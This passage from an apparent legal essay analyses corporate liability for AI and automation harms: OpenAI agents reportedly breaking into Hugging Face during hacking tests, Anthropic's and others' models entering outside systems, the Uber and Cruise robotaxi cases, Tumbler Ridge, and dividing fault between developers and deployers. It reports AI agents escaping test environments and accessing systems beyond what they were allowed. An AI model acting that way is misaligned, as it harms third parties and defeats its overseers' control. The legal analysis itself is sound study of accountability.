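They would still have to show that OpenAI did so intentionally. OpenAI meant its models to break into targets it had set up for the test. Criminal courts sometimes transfer an intention from one victim to another. If a man shoots at his enemy and hits a bystander, the law treats him as having meant to hit the bystander. That doctrine wouldn't help here, because attacking one's own test targets is lawful, so there is no criminal intention to transfer. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security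 researcher Marcus Hutchins says the law requires "that you knowingly hack a website".

Adding up what employees knew would show that OpenAI was running a serious risk, but not that it meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. More warnings would make the risk look greater and the decision to restart look worse. They would amount to something like intent only if they showed that an intrusion on outsiders was practically certain.

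### Does the recklessness provision help?

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish see a way around this in the offense of reckless damage. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), they suggest that a prosecutor or a victim could call it reckless to give a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, switch off its safeguards and leave it even a restricted connection to the outside world. This is a plausible description of recklessness, especially for the tests that resumed on July 7.

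The provision requires intent for the access and recklessness only for the damage. It applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. A student who enters a hospital's records system out of curiosity and crashes it fits this well, because she meant to get in and took a chance on the damage. But OpenAI took a chance on whether its models would get into anybody's system. To convict it, a court would have to accept recklessness about the access too. The offense of causing damage and loss requires no recklessness, but it also requires intentional access. An executive order of June 2026 directs federal prosecutors to prioritize illegal hacking with AI, but an executive order cannot change the elements of a crime.

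Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had not meant to do any damage. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld his conviction because the statute at the time required prosecutors to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. He received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

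The case shows that a person can be guilty of what a program does after it leaves his control, even if the harm is larger than he expected. But Morris released his program intending it to enter computers he had no right to use. A closer comparison to OpenAI would be a Morris who tested his program on a closed network in his own laboratory and did not intend it to get out. The Second Circuit did not have to decide that case, but its reasoning suggests that he would have been acquitted.

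The other case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia let a car owner's claim against Porsche go ahead after a remote software update had damaged the car. Porsche had meant to send the update to the car, even though it had not meant to cause harm.

British law has a similar structure. Besides the basic hacking offense, the Computer Misuse Act has one for reckless damage, but it applies only if the defendant knew that the act causing the damage was unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should itself be a crime. A new offense seems better than stretching the word "intentionally", because Parliament or Congress could decide how great the danger must be, and companies would know the rule in advance.

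On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the intrusion, under a somewhat broader state law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the state's computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes it to be accessed*. OpenAI's agents clearly did the accessing, so the second phrase makes that part of the case easier to prove. The nonprofit also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

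AB 316 removes an excuse, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Even if that is true, OpenAI can reply that it knew only about trouble inside its own systems. That reply would be much weaker if its staff had known before July that agents were regularly entering *other* organizations' computers. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so when any employee first learned of this could be among the most important facts in the case.

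### What a negligence claim would need

Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused its loss through that failure. OpenAI's published statement about the monitors would help show the last two, because it implies that an available precaution would probably have given OpenAI time to stop the attack.

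Under the Learned Hand test, the warnings matter because they change the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring the tests would cost $100,000 and prevent a breach that would do $5 million of damage. If the chance of a breach is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, and a court would not require the monitoring. If agents have just taken over an internal service and the chance has risen to 10%, the expected loss is $500,000, and leaving the monitors off is negligent. Leaving them off could therefore have been defensible in April but negligent by July 7.

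Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering its losses through a negligence claim. Its main loss was probably the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems again, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The federal computer crime statute does let victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but only if someone violated the statute, which requires intent, and it expressly excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face may therefore be unable to recover its costs without proving intent.

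If a victim wants more than compensation, what the company's leaders knew matters again. In California, a court can normally order a company to pay punitive damages for an employee's wrong only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified it, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. This civil rule is close to the identification theory. If OpenAI's account of what its leaders understood is accurate, Hugging Face would have trouble meeting that condition, even if it could easily prove that OpenAI had been careless.

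### A misconfiguration and a choice

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had also entered the systems of three outside organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected. Cohen and colleagues note that Anthropic found the intrusions only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review old tests, and that two of the three organizations had not noticed them.

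Anthropic counted four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, and judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Meta has admitted something similar, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

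There is some truth in treating Anthropic's case as an accident and OpenAI's as a choice. A company that switches off safeguards at least knows they are off, whereas one that connects a computer to the internet by mistake does not know the risk it is taking. If Congress made it a crime to test dangerous models recklessly, deliberately reducing safeguards could be evidence of guilt, while a simple misconfiguration normally could not.

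But OpenAI had a good reason for its choice. A company that never tests a model without safeguards will not know what the model could do if someone removed them. The belief that the models could not get out made the tests acceptable, but both companies were wrong about that. Anthropic's mistake may have been easier to avoid, since checking whether a test environment can reach the internet is simpler than finding a flaw no one has discovered. Its intrusions also went unnoticed for longer.

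The more important difference is what each company had already learned. By July 7, several people at OpenAI had seen agents break the rules of their environment, and the company resumed the tests anyway. Anthropic has described a setup error, and the available accounts mention no comparable series of alerts. If its staff had seen an agent reach the internet and let the tests continue, the original mistake would be a poor excuse for what happened afterward. Whether someone chose the wrong setting or chose to remove a safeguard should matter even less for compensation, because the company whose systems were broken into has the same repairs to pay for either way.

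Punishing only deliberate decisions could also favor companies that let their safeguards lapse without deciding to. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defense against a claim of recklessness, but it would also show exactly who was aware of the danger. A company that never made a decision would have no such record, so courts would need to treat that failure as a fault in itself.

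### The official inquiries

The first official response in the United States came under civil law. On August 4, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and a halt to the tests until OpenAI showed it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), whose office led the group.

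Alabama went further with a subpoena, announced on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). It relies only on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, and it requires the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The request is very broad, but the answers could show whether concerns reached anyone senior, which OpenAI's published account leaves unclear.

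On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion, apparently the first state to do so. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which broadly means unreasonably endangering the public, and of misleading people about how carefully it ran its tests. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. A court may have to decide which, because ignoring a warning is much more blameworthy than missing it.

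California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a claim of organizational fault. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety. The complaint also uses the word "knowingly," but applies it to developing models without adequate safeguards, which is far easier to prove than knowledge of the attack. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

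The Next Web's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state wants $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, and a court order to stop the harm. The total would depend on how violations are counted. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, whereas counting a million misled users separately would cost it $2.5 billion.

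The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient in its view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office was already looking into an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Next Web reported in *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

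Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's highest court interpreted a similar requirement in data-protection law and held that a company can be at fault even if its management neither took part in the violation nor knew about it. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, the Commission will not have to find a guilty executive, and the ignorance of OpenAI's leaders will not be a defense.

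The companies have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply at all, because it exempts research and both sets of intrusions happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the intrusions as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. OpenAI's case is stronger because the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. But OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so the Commission may find it easier to base a case on that model.

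## When warnings were known but not acted on

According to OpenAI, nobody in charge understood what its agents were doing during the Hugging Face intrusion. Ignorance was harder to claim in three other cases. An Uber manager had described the dangers of the company's test cars in writing. At the robotaxi company Cruise, more than 100 employees knew a fact that the company did not tell several regulators. OpenAI had considered telling the police about a violent user months before that user killed eight people.

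*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that disasters usually happen when people know about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures keep organizations from acting on them. Its examples include Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The argument is probably right about the disasters the paper covers, but investigators search for warnings after a catastrophe, and hardly anyone studies warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. So if a company had an old warning in its files, a court also has to know what the warning said, who read it and what they could have done in the time they had.

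### Uber: an email five days before the crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

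The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its human operators to watch for them.

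The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

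That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to prevent a crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or safety plan, and Uber had given a safety manager's duties to a head of operations with no experience in the field. The other contributing factors the board named were Herzberg's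 decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests.

Some of Uber's managers had heard about part of this. On March 13, Robbie Miller, a departing operations manager, sent them an email. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller also wrote that some backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that repeated violations rarely got anyone fired. According to *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018), he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Gizmodo reports that the email went to the head of the self-driving division, its vice president of software, and five other executives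 and lawyers.

Miller's figure on damage is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. The board counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller may have been including minor scrapes and cars that people were driving by hand. His warning about the operators is more important, because it described the weakness that mattered five days later. Uber had time in those five days to park the cars or put a second person in them, though not to redesign the software.

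### The moral crumple zone

Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney cleared the company in a one-page letter that gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). The letter recommends an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

The case against Vasquez went on for another four years. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

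The Uber crash is a common example of a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This person is usually the human operator closest to the accident, who had only limited control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

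In Elish's main examples, companies also knew about a problem before the accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The pilots, two of whom had mostly monitored automated planes, lost control, and 228 people died. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, but those on that plane had not yet been replaced.

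Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public did not hear about it until nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the technicians escaped blame. She concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicized accident, before anyone has examined the system. In Tempe, the police chief said within about a week that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

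Vasquez fits the idea only partly, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. But the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Uber had good reason to expect such distraction. In the 11 months before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, even though it checked the recordings only occasionally. Vasquez was at fault, but so was the company that made her its last safeguard and rarely checked on her. Polk did not explain the charging decision, and Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, so it is impossible to tell whether the tendency she describes influenced that decision.

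The theories of corporate fault give quite different results. Identification is less of an obstacle here than in most cases, because the warning reached the head of the division. But a British prosecutor would still need to prove that a senior person's own gross negligence caused the death. According to Corbett, Uber discussed Miller's concerns in a safety review after the crash, but it is unclear what anyone did with them in the five days before it. A conviction would be unlikely on that evidence.

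Aggregating what employees knew would add facts that were not in the email. The engineers had limited the car's braking, assuming that an operator would take over. Other people had removed the second operator, and supervisors knew that some operators used their phones. If this knowledge is combined, Uber knew that its substitute for hard braking was unreliable, which makes the company look considerably worse than any one of these employees.

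The theory of organizational fault fits this case best. If the crash had happened in the UK, prosecutors could have charged Uber under the Corporate Manslaughter Act and argued that the missing safety department, the cut in staff and the unwatched recordings amounted to a gross breach of its duty. They would have had to show that senior management played a substantial part in the breach, which seems possible because these were decisions about how to run the whole program. Uber could have argued that its operator broke a clear rule, but that defense would have been weaker than usual because the company seldom enforced the rule.

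The warnings make little difference to compensation, because Uber would normally be vicariously liable for its operator's carelessness even without them. It settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer 2019). Strict liability for the car as a defective product is less certain, even under the EU's new directive, because the car was a prototype that was not on the market.

### Cruise: what the car did and what people reported

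On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software misread the accident as a side collision, so the car started to pull over and dragged the woman 20 feet, trapped underneath, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). She survived with severe injuries. A long investigation never established what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen, according to Fortune (2024).

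The dragging and the reporting that followed raise separate legal questions. No employee decided that the car should move with a person under it. To hold Cruise responsible for the injuries the dragging caused, a court would look at how the company designed and tested the car, or would treat the car as a defective product. What Cruise's staff learned the next morning would not affect that decision. Identification and aggregation would help only if somebody had known before the crash that the software could make this mistake.

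People did all of the reporting. Staff and contractors whom Cruise sent to the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, including one of a trail of blood. Cruise has acknowledged that its leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*, a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that over 100 employees knew before a meeting with the San Francisco mayor's office that day.

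Cruise also met with state and federal regulators, and played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff "did not verbally point out these facts", according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Early messages to some regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise's first press statement also left out the dragging. The employees who issued it did not yet know about the dragging, but the company did not correct the statement after they found out.

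Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what had gone wrong. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and messages and interviewed 88 current and former employees (Electrek, 2024). They found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) quotes the lawyers, who listed "a failure of leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials among the causes. Cruise had been preoccupied with correcting reports that its car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident. The lawyers called California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permit a "self-inflicted wound", according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

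There are reasons for caution about the firm's findings. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also found only that the evidence does not establish an intent to mislead, which is weaker than finding that everyone was honest.

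The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened their own investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road-safety regulator a $1.5 million civil penalty for filing incomplete crash reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and the prosecutors agreed to suspend the charge for three years if it met their conditions. No court tested the admission or the law firm's conclusion. The two are hard to reconcile, although a company may also admit to an offense because a trial would cost more than the fine.

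Whether Cruise's report was a crime depends little on the company's use of AI. Its leaders knew about the dragging, so the company knew even under identification, the traditional English test, which counts only what people near the top know and intend. The theories differ over the company's purpose in submitting the report. If the employee who wrote it knew about the dragging and left it out to avoid trouble, US federal law would make Cruise guilty whatever that employee's rank, while identification would require someone near the top. If the writer did not know, and the leaders who did know never read the report, combining their knowledge under aggregation would show that the company knew its report was incomplete, but not that it wanted to influence anyone. Organizational fault would then best describe what happened, as the law firm's account of uncoordinated departments suggests. That theory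 would support a penalty for bad reporting more easily than a conviction for deceit.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI said afterward that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its misuse detection systems flagged the account for violent content. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

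The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. According to the report, some saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI later said it had found a second account, and that under its revised rules it would have reported the first one.

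Survivors and families are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In early September, 30 more people joined them, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier, David Eby, says the new lawsuits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation.

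OpenAI has responded with dozens of motions asking a US court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that any lawsuit belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The location could matter greatly to the families because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. A few days later, the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). These claims are allegations, and the Journal's account of the internal debate rests on unnamed sources.

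If that account is accurate, it hardly matters which theory a court uses to decide what OpenAI knew. Senior people had the information and made a decision, so their knowledge counts as the company's even under the identification doctrine. Aggregation would add little, because employees had already told the people in charge what they knew. A court interested in organizational fault would look at the threshold for calling the police and who could make exceptions to it, but those were management decisions too.

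The duty to act raises the hard questions, because common-law courts do not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A company whose users confide in a chatbot may learn similar things, but it lacks a therapist's training and relationship with a patient. The psychologist also knew whom the patient wanted to kill. The families could reply that OpenAI took on some responsibility when it reviewed the account and considered reporting it.

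They would also have to show that a report in June 2025 would have made a difference the following February. The police already knew about the shooter because they had visited the family's home over mental-health concerns. That history could help either side, since officers who had been to the home might have taken a new warning seriously or might have done no more than before.

Strict liability does not avoid these problems. A plaintiff claiming that ChatGPT was a defective product would have to identify a defect that contributed to the shooting, but the province's complaint is about what people at OpenAI failed to do.

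A criminal case would meet the same obstacle, because a failure to act is criminal negligence only if the law already required the act. Canada's Criminal Code has an unusually broad attribution rule for crimes of negligence, which lets a court add together what several of a company's representatives did if the senior officer responsible for that part of the business fell markedly short of reasonable care. But this rule would not help prosecutors unless OpenAI had a legal duty to report.

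### Where the choice of theory matters

The theories disagree most when knowledge is scattered, and least when managers had the facts and made a decision:

| Case | Where the knowledge was | How much the choice of theory matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | In separate teams; leaders did not understand it, by OpenAI's account | A great deal |
| Uber crash | The warning about operators had reached executives, but other facts were lower down | A lot for a criminal charge, little for compensation |
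| Cruise's false report | With its leaders and over 100 employees | Little for knowledge, more for intent |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Reportedly with the leaders who made the decision | Hardly at all |

Theories of corporate responsibility are mainly about whose knowledge and conduct count as the company's. When the people at the top knew about the risk and made the decision, their knowledge and conduct count as the company's under every theory. The company then has to defend itself on other grounds, such as that it had no duty to act or that the risk looked too small to require action.

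Good internal communication can make a company easier to blame. At OpenAI, employees apparently took a worrying case to their superiors, as safety experts would want. If they had banned the account without telling anyone, the company's leaders would now have a better defense.

### The incentive not to look

If the law punishes a company for ignoring what it knew, companies may conclude that it is safer not to find out. A rival of OpenAI that never checked its users' messages, for example, would have had no warning and so could not have been punished for ignoring one.

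Whether the lesson is correct depends on how the law treats ignorance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $1 million. The tests that would reveal the flaw cost $50,000, and repairing it costs $300,000. The company's expected costs are:

| What the company does | If it pays only for dangers it knew about | If it also pays for dangers it should have found |
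|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Tests and repairs the flaw | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Tests and ignores the result | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |

In the middle column, the company saves $350,000 by staying ignorant. In the last column, testing and repairing is by far the cheapest choice. The objection is therefore strong against rules that require actual knowledge, as those for most serious crimes do, but weak against negligence, which also covers what a company should have known. Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance, at least for companies that can pay damages.

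Uber, for example, could have used its cameras to watch its operators but mostly didn't, so it knew little about what Vasquez in particular was doing. The NTSB still listed the poor oversight among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death. A court can also count poor oversight against a company in a negligence case, though it has to decide how much monitoring or testing is reasonable. That is easier to decide for cameras a company has already installed than for tests of AI models, which have no settled standard yet. Comparing the company with similar ones, as Diamantis suggests, would help unless the whole industry has stopped checking for problems.

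Reporting to the police is a harder problem, because a company can also report too much. Suppose a chatbot company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users go on to attack someone. If it reports them all, the police receive 2,000 reports for every attacker, and thousands of people who were writing fiction or venting their anger come under suspicion. If human reviewers narrow the list to 200 accounts that include four of the attackers, the police receive 50 reports for each of those four, but the company misses the fifth. A court that made the company pay for the fifth attack without considering the thousands of harmless users it didn't report would push it toward reporting everyone or not checking at all. It would be fairer to ask whether the company's threshold and review were reasonable given what it could see at the time.

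Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate with investigators. A similar law for AI incidents could encourage companies to share the results of their own tests and reviews. It should protect the investigators' conclusions but not the company's original records, because a victim who could not use an email like Miller's would find it much harder to prove that anyone had been warned.

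## Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was no need to divide responsibility between two companies. But most businesses buy their models from someone else. If such a model causes harm, a court may find that both the developer and the deployer were careless, and must then decide how much of the loss each should bear. Lawyers call dividing the loss by percentage "comparative fault."

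Only civil courts divide responsibility this way. In a criminal court, if two companies both committed a fraud, each is fully guilty rather than 60% or 40% guilty, though the judge may fine them different amounts.

### Control, knowledge, cost and profit

At least four principles could guide the division, and in the lending-agent example each of them gives a reason to blame both companies:

| Principle | Lender | Developer |
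|---|---|---|
| Control | Wrote the sales instruction and removed the check on messages | Trained the model and could retrain it |
| Knowledge | Had logged 12 complaints | Had seen the model invent terms to close sales |
| Cheapest prevention | Could have kept the check | Could have sent a warning |
| Profit | Earned money on the loans | Earned fees for the use of its model |

Control is a natural place to start, because it makes little sense to blame a company for something it could not have changed. Only the lender could decide which messages went out unread, and only the developer could change the model's tendencies. Both companies therefore belong in the case, but looking at control does little to settle what percentage of the blame each should bear.

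What each company knew separates them more sharply. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, used this test in 2024 when he disagreed with the Commission's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson thought the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break the law with it. That test would protect a developer whose customer secretly planned to cheat borrowers, but it offers less protection to the developer in the example, whose own testers had seen the model invent terms.

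A developer can also reduce its share of responsibility by warning its customers about the model's flaws. Herbosch argues that a doctor who uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate should share the blame for its mistakes, and that a user's responsibility should grow with the ability to make an informed decision. But the warning has to be specific. If the developer had said only that the model "can make mistakes", the lender would not have learned that the model invents terms to close sales.

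Under the third principle, the company that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which economists call the least-cost avoider, should bear most of the loss. Herbosch thinks this is usually the developer, which chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost over all its customers through its prices. But the answer can depend on how many customers are counted. Suppose the developer could train the habit out of its model for $500,000, while a check on outgoing messages costs each deployer $5,000. The check is far cheaper for one lender, but retraining is cheaper overall once more than 100 companies use the model. With 1,000 companies, the checks would cost $5 million in total. A court that hears one lender's case may not consider the other deployers, and so may assign too little blame to the developer of a widely used model.

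Dividing the loss by profit gives the strangest results. If the lender earned $190,000 from the loans and the developer earned $10,000 in fees, the lender would bear 95% of the loss. The developer would have little reason to fix the model, even if nobody else could. Profit is a good reason to make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault, but it doesn't measure fault, because a company can earn a lot from a part of the business that worked properly.

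The best approach is probably to ask what each company knew or should have known, and what it could reasonably have done about it. By that standard both companies in the example did badly, because the developer could easily have given a warning and the lender already had the check.

### Why causes do not add up to 100%

In the example, we can't avoid these judgments by measuring how much of the harm each company caused, because each company's failure was necessary for the whole $200,000 loss. The model invented a promise, and nothing stopped it from reaching customers. Nobody would have lost anything if the developer had fixed the model's tendency to invent promises, or if the lender had kept the check. Counting each failure as a full cause gives a total of 200%, but there is only one loss to pay for, so the shares of fault must add up to 100%.

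The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a more refined measure in 2004. To find how responsible one act is for an outcome, they ask how many other things would have had to be different before the outcome depended on that act alone. If the smallest such number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

The standard illustration is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of her supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one vote could matter, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to about 1.8 in the landslide.

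The same thing happens with companies:

| What would have prevented the loss | Developer's degree | Lender's degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by either company, as in the example | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action by both companies together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each company could have acted the same way in both rows. The numbers differ because the measure depends on how the failures combine to cause the harm. It also gives a small slip and an outrageous one the same score if each was necessary for the harm, so a court could not use it as a share of fault.

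Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, based on what each party believed. They average the party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. If the developer saw a 50% chance that a customer would use its model without a check on messages, its blame for leaving the flaw in place is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. If the product manager saw only a 20% chance that the model would invent terms, the lender's blame for removing the check is 0.2.

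A company shouldn't benefit from being too optimistic, so a court would do better to use the probability a careful company would have estimated. Suppose a careful lender would have tested the agent before removing the check, and put the risk at 75%. The lender's blame then rises to 0.75. Scaling this and the developer's 0.5 to add up to 100% gives the lender 60% and the developer 40%. The scaling is not part of Chockler and Halpern's theory, and real juries simply choose percentages, but the calculation shows how much the division depends on what each company should have expected.

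### Who pays the $200,000?

Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault to the lender and 40% to the developer, and the customers overcome the obstacles to suing a developer over a purely financial loss. How much they can collect from each company still depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, whereas joint and several liability lets the customers collect the full award from either one. Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromise used in some US states, in which only a defendant with more than half of the fault can owe the whole award.

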